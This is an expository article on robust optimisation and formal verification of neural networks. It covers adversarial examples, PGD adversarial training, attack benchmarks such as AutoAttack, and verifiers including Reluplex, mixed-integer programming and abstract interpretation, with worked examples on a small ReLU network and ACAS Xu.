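# Robust optimisation and formal methods as combined approaches to dependable AI

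## What robust optimisation and formal methods are

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematics for finding decisions whose worst result, over a stated set of possibilities, is as good as possible. Formal methods are techniques from computer science for proving or disproving that a system meets a mathematically stated property. The two developed separately, robust optimisation in the design of trusses, antennas and portfolios with imperfect data, and formal methods in checking that programs and chips do what they should. Since about 2018 researchers have combined them to train neural networks and then prove how those networks behave over whole ranges of inputs. Testing alone can miss failures, because a network that classifies an image correctly can still fail on a copy with changes too small for a person to notice (an adversarial example).

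### Robust optimisation

Ordinary optimisation finds the values of variables that minimise an objective function while satisfying a list of constraints. It treats every number in the problem as exact, though many are forecasts or measurements. Nemirovski (2012) reports in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* that in 13 of 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard library of test problems, random changes of 0.01% in the uncertain data made the supposedly optimal solution violate some constraint by more than 50%. An optimal solution tends to lie at the edge of what the constraints allow, so a small change in the data can make it violate them.

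An early remedy came from Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, who replaced fixed inequalities with a requirement that one set contain another. It was a very cautious scheme, in effect assuming every coefficient to be as bad as it could be, and by Nemirovski's account the field ignored it for more than two decades. The revival came in the late 1990s. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, laid out the general theory, while Laurent El Ghaoui and his co-authors developed the same approach in parallel. The central object is a problem with two layers:

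minimise over x the largest value of f(x, u) over all u in U

Here x is the decision, u is the uncertain data, and U is the perturbation set, which this literature calls the uncertainty set. Any constraints must hold for every u in U. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call the two-layer problem the robust counterpart of the original one. Nemirovski assumes that the decision is made before the data are known, that the constraints cannot be violated while the data stay inside U, and that the decision maker takes no responsibility for anything outside U. A robust guarantee therefore holds only within the chosen set.

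As it stands, the robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints, one for each u. For linear constraints there is a way out. Take a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, where each coefficient may lie anywhere between aᵢ − dᵢ and aᵢ + dᵢ. Only the worst choice of coefficients matters, and it is easy to find: the left side is largest when each coefficient moves by its full dᵢ, upwards if xᵢ is positive and downwards if xᵢ is negative. Each such move adds dᵢ|xᵢ|. The infinite family is thus equivalent to one fixed constraint:

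Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ dᵢ|xᵢ| ≤ b

The absolute values make the problem only slightly harder to solve. Replacing each |xᵢ| with a new variable uᵢ, where −uᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, turns the constraints back into linear inequalities that a standard solver can handle.

Suppose the constraint is 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12. The point (3, 2) just satisfies it, since 6 + 6 = 12. Now suppose each coefficient may be off by up to 0.5. The added term is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, so the left side can reach 14.5 and (3, 2) is no longer acceptable. The point (2, 2) is still acceptable, because 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. However, if the coefficients turn out to be exactly 2 and 3, (2, 2) uses only 10 of the 12 units available, so guarding against the uncertainty leaves 2 units unused.

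The worst case depends on the set's shape as well as its size. In the example, both coefficients can take their worst values at once. If the two errors, measured in units of 0.5, must instead stay within a disc of radius 1, the added term at (3, 2) becomes √(1.5² + 1²), about 1.8, and the left side can reach only 13.8.

A robust design sometimes performs almost as well under expected conditions as a design optimised for them alone. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a cantilever arm of thin elastic bars and measured its compliance, which is lower for stiffer structures. The best design for a single expected load had a compliance of 1 under that load, but some loads only a tenth as large raised it above 3,360. The robust design had a compliance of 1.0024 under the expected load and at most 1.003 under the smaller loads.

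The main alternative to robust optimisation is stochastic optimisation, which assigns probabilities to the uncertain data. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, compared the two on a portfolio of ten risky assets. Eight stochastic problems took about 5.2 hours to solve, while 600 robust ones took just under ten minutes. The stochastic portfolios did slightly better on the original data, but once the past returns contained random errors of up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio always beat them. Bertsimas and colleagues also warn that the robust version of an easy problem may not be easy, which is the most important caveat for neural networks.

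### Formal methods

Formal methods start from a specification, the exact statement of what someone wants to prove. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. A modern specification usually has two parts, a condition on the inputs (the precondition) and a condition on the outputs that must hold whenever the precondition does (the postcondition). Albarghouthi points out that nobody can fully specify what a cat-recognising network should do, as Turing could for his routine, because people train networks precisely for tasks they cannot define mathematically. They can still write partial specifications, for example that a small change to a photograph must not change its label, or that a collision-avoidance network must turn an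 aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

Model checking determines whether a system meets a specification by exhaustively searching the system's possible states. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, describe the method, which they helped to found in the early 1980s. An engineer represents a circuit or protocol as a finite graph of states and writes the required property in temporal logic, a notation for claims about time such as "these two processes never use the shared resource at once". A program then explores the graph and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks it. The main obstacle is that the number of states grows quickly, since n processes with m states each can have mⁿ combined states. Engineers have found many ways to limit that growth, but a network whose inputs are real numbers has no finite list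 of inputs to search.

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, computes with sets instead of single values. Each set must contain everything the program could produce at that point, and may contain more. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, and max(0, 2x + 1) lies between 0 and 3, so two steps of arithmetic cover infinitely many inputs. The drawback is that the computed sets can be larger than necessary. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the range −1 to 1, because an interval doesn't record where a value came from. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that more expressive shapes give tighter answers but take more computation.

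Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers look for values that make a logical formula true when the formula also contains arithmetic. To prove a specification, the user uses the solver to search for an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the specification holds. This method needs no approximation, but a formula with n two-way choices can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check.

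A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification for a given network or to find an input that violates it. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance correctly. An SMT-based verifier can be both in theory. The interval calculation is sound but incomplete, so a property it fails to prove may still be true. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, note that incomplete methods compensate by scaling to larger networks.

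Incomplete verifiers are fast because they use relaxation, which means replacing the network with a simpler set or function that contains every behaviour of the original. Any property that holds for the relaxation also holds for the network, but the network may have properties that the relaxation lacks. A certificate is a checkable object or computation that establishes the property, such as a bound or a written-out proof. For verifiers that work on a simplified network, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part certificate in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. One part proves that the simplified network meets the specification, and the other proves that the simplification is sound for the real network. A sceptic can then check the proofs without trusting the program that found them.

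### Networks, margins and perturbation sets

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once we know which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving zero), the network is linear, so the difficulty of analysing it comes from the number of possible on–off patterns. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on example data.

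A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the output is correct when the margin is positive. For images, a common perturbation set lets every pixel change by at most ε, independently of the others. This set, called an ℓ∞ ball, is a box centred on the image, the same shape as the set of uncertain coefficients in the robust constraint above. The classifier is robust at that image if its margin stays positive everywhere in the box. This condition is a specification, and checking it means finding the smallest margin in the box.

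A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Call it the small network. Its neurons compute the same quantities as the first layer of an example that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use, and its margin is

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1

The perturbation set is the box with ε = 1 around the point (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5. Two ReLUs give four cases:

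- If x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at least 0, both neurons are on and x₂ cancels out. The margin is 2.5 − 2x₁. Since x₁ is at most 1, it is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 exactly when x₁ = 1.
- If x₁ + x₂ is at least 0 and x₁ − x₂ is negative, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂. Here x₁ is smaller than x₂, which is at most 1, so the two add up to less than 2 and the margin stays above 0.5.
- If x₁ + x₂ is negative and x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the same argument works with −x₂ in place of x₂, and the margin again stays above 0.5.
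- If both are negative, both neurons are off and the margin is 2.5.

When x₁ = 1, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are at least 0 for every x₂ in the box, so the first case covers that whole edge. The true minimum is therefore 0.5, reached at every point on that edge and nowhere else. Together, the four cases prove that the network is correct on the entire box.

Random testing could not have shown this. Points drawn at random will almost surely never land exactly on the edge x₁ = 1, so the lowest margin in the sample will be somewhat above 0.5, and however many points are tested, a worse one could lie between them. Going through all the cases rules that out, but a network with 1,000 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with more than 300 digits. Some shortcuts exist, but Singh and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on every instance.

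### Why the two fit together

Applied to a network, the two-layer problem of robust optimisation becomes a recipe for training. Urban, in *Machine Learning Interpretability and Verification*, a set of lecture slides, writes it in essentially this form:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of the largest loss L(f(θ, x′), y) for x′ in C(x)

The weights θ are the decision, the perturbed input x′ is the uncertain data, and C(x) is the perturbation set around x. A deep network has no formula for the inner maximum comparable to the term Σ dᵢ|xᵢ| for a linear constraint. Nemirovski gives a simple example of the difficulty. If a constraint limits a sum of absolute values and the uncertain data range over a box, checking whether a given point is robust is already NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Such a sum is a network with one hidden layer, because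 |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). An optimiser can still search the box for harmful inputs and train against them, but the search does not establish whether it has found the worst one.

A verifier can settle that question for networks it can handle, but it does not improve them. Ordinary training does not use the specification, so, as Singh and colleagues observe, the resulting networks often fail to satisfy it. Adding harmful examples to the training data helps, but verifiers usually still cannot prove the resulting networks safe. Provability also has little value by itself, since a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust but useless.

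According to Urban, machine-learning researchers minimise a lower bound on the worst-case loss by training on the worst inputs an attack can find, while researchers in formal methods minimise an upper bound, which they compute with a sound relaxation. The true worst case lies between the two, so only the upper bound guarantees that the loss cannot exceed a given value. Lowering that bound is an optimisation problem over the model's weights, so robust optimisation can reduce the worst-case loss while formal methods prove a limit on it. In 2018 several groups began combining the two by including the proved bound in the training loss.

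## Training against attacks, from 2013

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise the size of the change plus the network's loss on the wrong label. This worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than ten times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet left accuracy at 51%. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some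 trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is how close networks are to being linear. Take a linear score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let every pixel change by at most ε. As in the robust linear constraint of the previous section, the worst case moves every pixel by its full ε, which here shifts the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. That sum grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves by more than ε, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the worst loss over the whole box therefore has an exact formula:

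log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε Σ|wᵢ|))

Goodfellow and colleagues applied this worst-case change with ε = 0.25 to images of 3s and 7s, and the error rate of a logistic regression classifier rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks have no such formula, but their gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method treats the network as linear and changes every pixel by ε in one step, up or down according to the gradient's sign. With ε = 0.25, it made a network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. Training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked digits cut that error rate to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%, as the linear account would predict, since random changes mostly cancel out in the sum.

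The 17.9% is a score against the same one-step attack that produced the training examples. A network can learn to resist that attack alone.

### Training as robust optimisation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the guarantee they wanted instead of from a particular attack. They fixed a set S of allowed perturbations and stated training as the min–max problem given at the end of the previous section. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation in S can cause a large loss on that image, whichever attack is used. In this formulation, an attack tries to solve the inner maximisation and training solves the outer minimisation. The fast gradient sign method is a crude one-step attempt at the inner maximisation.

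Their own attempt was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising within a set. For a box of radius ε around an image x, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Return any pixel that has left the box to the nearest value allowed (the projection).
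5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Training then updates the weights using the loss on the final image instead of the original. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, since ReLUs have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues instead relied on observing that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

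They also tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The searches ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist. Restarting PGD is weak evidence against such points, because it may be unable to reach them from any start.

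Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They allowed each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, to change by up to 8 (written ε = 8/255). They trained a wide residual network, a large design for its time, against seven PGD steps of size 2. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Network size mattered a great deal, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

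### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack proves that a network is not robust by producing an input on which it is wrong, but a failed attack leaves open whether such an input exists. The small network from the previous section illustrates why. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the true minimum over the box is 0.5.

When PGD searches for the lowest margin from (−0.5, 0), x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both equal −0.5 at the start, so both ReLUs are off. A small move in any direction leaves them off and the margin unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started, however many steps it runs. It returns a margin of 2.5, five times the true worst case. If the constant in the formula were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the network would be wrong all along the edge x₁ = 1, but the same search would return a positive margin of 1.5.

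The search succeeds when it starts from (0.5, 0). Both ReLUs are on there, so the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, and two steps of size 0.25 raise x₁ to 1 and lower the margin from 1.5 to 0.5. The dead region, where both ReLUs are off, fills a quarter of the box, so ten independent random starts have only about a one-in-a-million chance of all landing in it. Random restarts therefore make the attack effective on this network. However, even a search that ends at 0.5 doesn't show that 0.5 is the minimum, which had to be established by the four-case proof.

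Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the same failure in a published CIFAR-10 network. The usual training loss goes flat when a network is almost certain of its answer, and on this network nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. An improved version of PGD using that loss left accuracy at 79.67%, but other attacks run alongside it reduced accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made plain PGD far more effective.

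### How published defences fell

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole network, but none had been proved robust. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits on the attacker specified for each defence.

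Their workarounds were fairly simple. Some defences first cleaned up the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can run the operation as normal but treat it as having no effect when computing the gradient. If a defence altered the image randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. The six beaten defences kept at most 9% accuracy without the adversarial training that some of their designers had added. Mądry's training, which did not depend on bad gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

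Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does. The defences had all passed their designers' own tests, but the designers had too often tested with an attack that the defence happened to disable.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, tests defences with four attacks at fixed settings, so designers do not choose the attacks themselves. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are forms of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not flatten when the scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth uses random search instead of gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by distorting gradients. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 published models without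 random components. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, and one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. The figure for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### Scores since then

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 in July 2026. The best had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) had raised the robust accuracy record to that level from 73.71% by suppressing small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. None of the 98 models dates from after 2024.

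Making a classifier robust still lowers its accuracy on clean images. The record-holding robust model scores 5.9 percentage points below the best conventional classifier, and the average robust model scores 7.6 points below conventional networks of the same or a similar design.

Larger training runs have helped, but they require a great deal of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% by training on 300 million synthetic images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their fitted trends level off near 90%, and they estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because some no longer looked like their original class. If that result holds up, part of the remaining gap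 is due to a fault in the perturbation set, which includes images that should no longer be classified under their original label.

The gap between 75% and 90% is still large, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They generated images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to one class and found that these varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of a class vary along about ten. A class that fills nearly the whole space lies close to every image, so a small change is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had classes of lower dimension, which fits the explanation but doesn't show which causes which. Salvatore and colleagues also note that accuracy under attack, such as the 75.28%, is only an upper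 bound on true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may yet appear.

### Robustness to a shifted distribution

One early method did come with a guarantee, of a different kind. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the adversary change the probability distribution that produces the data instead of each image separately. The perturbation set is a ball of distributions around the true one, P₀:

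minimise over θ the largest expected loss under P, for all P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability. The cost c(z, z₀) of moving an example from z₀ to z is typically the squared distance between them. The budget ρ limits only the average cost, so with ρ = 0.01 the adversary could move every image by 0.1, or move one image in a hundred by 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

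To make the problem tractable, Sinha and colleagues charge the adversary a price γ for movement instead of imposing a hard limit. Each training example z₀ then contributes

φ(z₀) = the largest value of loss(z) − γ c(z, z₀) over all z

If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the penalty's curvature outweighs the loss's, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak. Gradient ascent can then easily find the inner maximum, which PGD cannot do in general. This argument fails for ReLU networks, because their slope jumps at kinks and no value of γ is large enough to cancel the jump. Sinha and colleagues used a smooth substitute called the ELU.

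The resulting certificate is statistical. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the draw of n training examples,

worst expected loss ≤ γρ + average of φ over the training examples + an error term

The error term shrinks as 1/√n and grows with t, the required confidence. The inequality holds for any ρ, but it is useful only when φ can be computed, which requires small perturbations and smooth networks. In the MNIST experiment, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. For larger perturbations the method is only a heuristic, and it did worse than rival forms of adversarial training. Sinha and colleagues also concede that the error term may be too large for security-critical use. Because the bound applies to a population average, it cannot certify that any particular image is safe.

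### The missing lower limit

In 2018, PGD gave a lower bound on the worst-case loss for an individual image, but no upper bound. Networks trained this way resist the attacks their designers tried, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) points out that they may still be vulnerable to stronger ones.

Attacks can only set an upper limit on the share of inputs that are safe, but a proof can set a lower one. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose designers had trained it so that its robustness could be proved. The designers had proved that at least 93.32% of the test digits were safe from any change in the perturbation set. AutoAttack showed that the true figure was at most 93.96%, leaving an uncertainty of 0.64 points. For Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the upper limit was 44.04%, and neither the training nor the attacks established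 a lower limit above zero.

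## The first proofs about trained networks, from 2010

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, produced some of the earliest proofs about trained networks, and the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) dates the field from their work. Their networks used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that solvers for linear arithmetic cannot handle, so they replaced it with a piecewise-linear approximation. Any proof that the simplified network was safe also held for the real one. When the solver found a counterexample that did not apply to the real network, they refined the approximation and tried again. This worked for networks of at most 20 hidden neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of networks with 300 hidden neurons.

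### Reluplex

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, looks for values that satisfy a list of linear equations while keeping every variable within its limits. If a variable is outside its limits, the method adjusts it, which may push others outside theirs, and repeats until every variable is within its limits or no adjustment can help. A ReLU is linear only once it is fixed as on or off, and 300 neurons can have 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, which is too many to solve a separate linear problem for each.

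Reluplex postpones that choice. It gives each neuron two variables, an input z and an output h, and at first lets them disagree. It then works as follows:

1. Bring every variable within its limits, using ordinary simplex steps.
2. Find a neuron where h differs from ReLU(z) and change one of the two to match the other. If that pushes another variable out of its limits, return to step 1.
3. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on (z ≥ 0 and h = z) and one with it off (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).
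4. Stop with a counterexample once all the values agree, or with a proof once every case has led to a contradiction.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the repairs on a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between 0 and 1. Suppose we want an x that makes the network's output at least 0.5. All variables start at 0, so Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5, which forces the first neuron's output h to 0.5 while its input z is still 0. Raising z to 0.5 repairs the neuron and forces x to 0.5. The second neuron's input is then −0.5 and its output is 0, which is correct for a ReLU, so the search has found an answer without splitting any neuron into cases.

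Reluplex also tightens the variables' limits as it runs, which can show whether a neuron is on or off without a split. In the small network from the first section, whose margin is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, a counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ to be at least 2.5. Neither output can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5, and both neurons must be on. But then h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. This contradiction proves the whole box safe without going through the four cases in the proof by hand.

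Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about 300-neuron networks, with a four-hour limit on each. Two of the four SMT solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem belongs to NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they translated 3-SAT into a question about networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them.

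Write true as 1, false as 0 and "not c" as 1 − c. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ then becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If at least one term is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and y is 1. If all three are 0, y is 0. The network sums y over all n clauses. The specification requires that this total never reach n, so a counterexample is a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also rule out values between 0 and 1. The formula Katz and colleagues print for this does not work. They require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a very small ε, but at x = 0.5 the sum is 0, which the condition allows. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0 fixes this, because for x between 0 and 1 it holds only at x = 0 and x = 1. The theorem therefore stands, and a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT problem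 quickly, which no known algorithm does.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

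Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad answer somewhere between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and searched for inputs that violated them. In words, the third states that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, it reads

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960, then s₀ > min(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)

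Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder and ψ is its relative heading, both in radians, and v and w are the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second. The score for "clear of conflict" is s₀, and the scores for the four turns are s₁ to s₄. A violation is an input in this range for which s₀ is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. These conditions are all linear, so Reluplex can search for such an input directly.

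| Property | Networks | Result | Time on settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
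| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
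| 10. Intruder far away, in another network: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The two properties were refuted for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. For property 2, the specification was at fault. Katz and colleagues decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

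Reluplex settled nine properties on at least one network. For these, the deepest nesting of splits, averaged over the networks tested, was between 21 and 69, far below the 300 neurons. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest. Proof time depended heavily on the size of the perturbation set. At one input point, proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds when each coordinate could change by up to 0.01, but about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

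Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof. The proved properties cover only the network's advice, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision.

### Writing a network as an integer programme

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave the on–off choice to an optimiser instead. A mixed-integer linear programme has linear constraints, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. Take the first neuron of the small network, whose input z = x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2. Its output h must satisfy

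- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ 2δ
- h ≤ z + 2(1 − δ)
- δ is 0 or 1

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. The fourth has no effect, since z + 2 is never negative. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. The third has no effect, since z is never more than 2. The five constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, the third constraint becomes h ≤ uδ and the fourth becomes h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

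To verify the small network, the user writes these constraints for both neurons, adds the limits on x₁ and x₂, and minimises 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. The solver returns 0.5, the true smallest margin. It uses branch and bound, which fixes some of the δs and solves linear programmes to discard whole groups of cases.

Good limits on z make the computation much faster. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the neuron is stable, meaning that it stays on or stays off over the whole perturbation set, and it needs no δ. Tjeng and colleagues first computed rough limits with interval arithmetic, then solved the slower linear programmes only for neurons that the rough limits had not shown to be stable. When they replaced each neuron's own l and u with a single symmetric limit, the average time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

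The full method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest harmful change to an MNIST image. On one MNIST network with ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of the test images, while the full method showed that the exact figure was 48.98%. The PGD result therefore overstated the network's robustness by almost ten percentage points.

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 images. The result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because the network classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly.

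### Carrying sets through the layers

Another way to reach larger networks is to give up completeness. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation to neural networks. The method encloses all the perturbed images in a geometric shape, computes after each layer a new shape that contains every possible result, and checks whether the final shape lies entirely within the correct class. If it does, the network is safe on the whole set. If not, the check is inconclusive.

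The choice of shape can decide whether a proof succeeds. Gehr and colleagues give an example with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a layer that computes y = 2x₁ − x₂. The true values of y are −1, 1, −1 and 2, so y ≥ −2 holds. The smallest box around the points lets x₁ range from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3 independently. This allows y to be as low as −3, and the proof fails. A zonotope is a shape that records how coordinates vary together by giving them shared terms:

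x₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and x₂ = 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃, with each e between −1 and 1

Substituting these gives y = 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃, because part of e₁ cancels out. The lowest possible value is now −2, and the proof succeeds. General polyhedra give even tighter bounds but take longer to compute.

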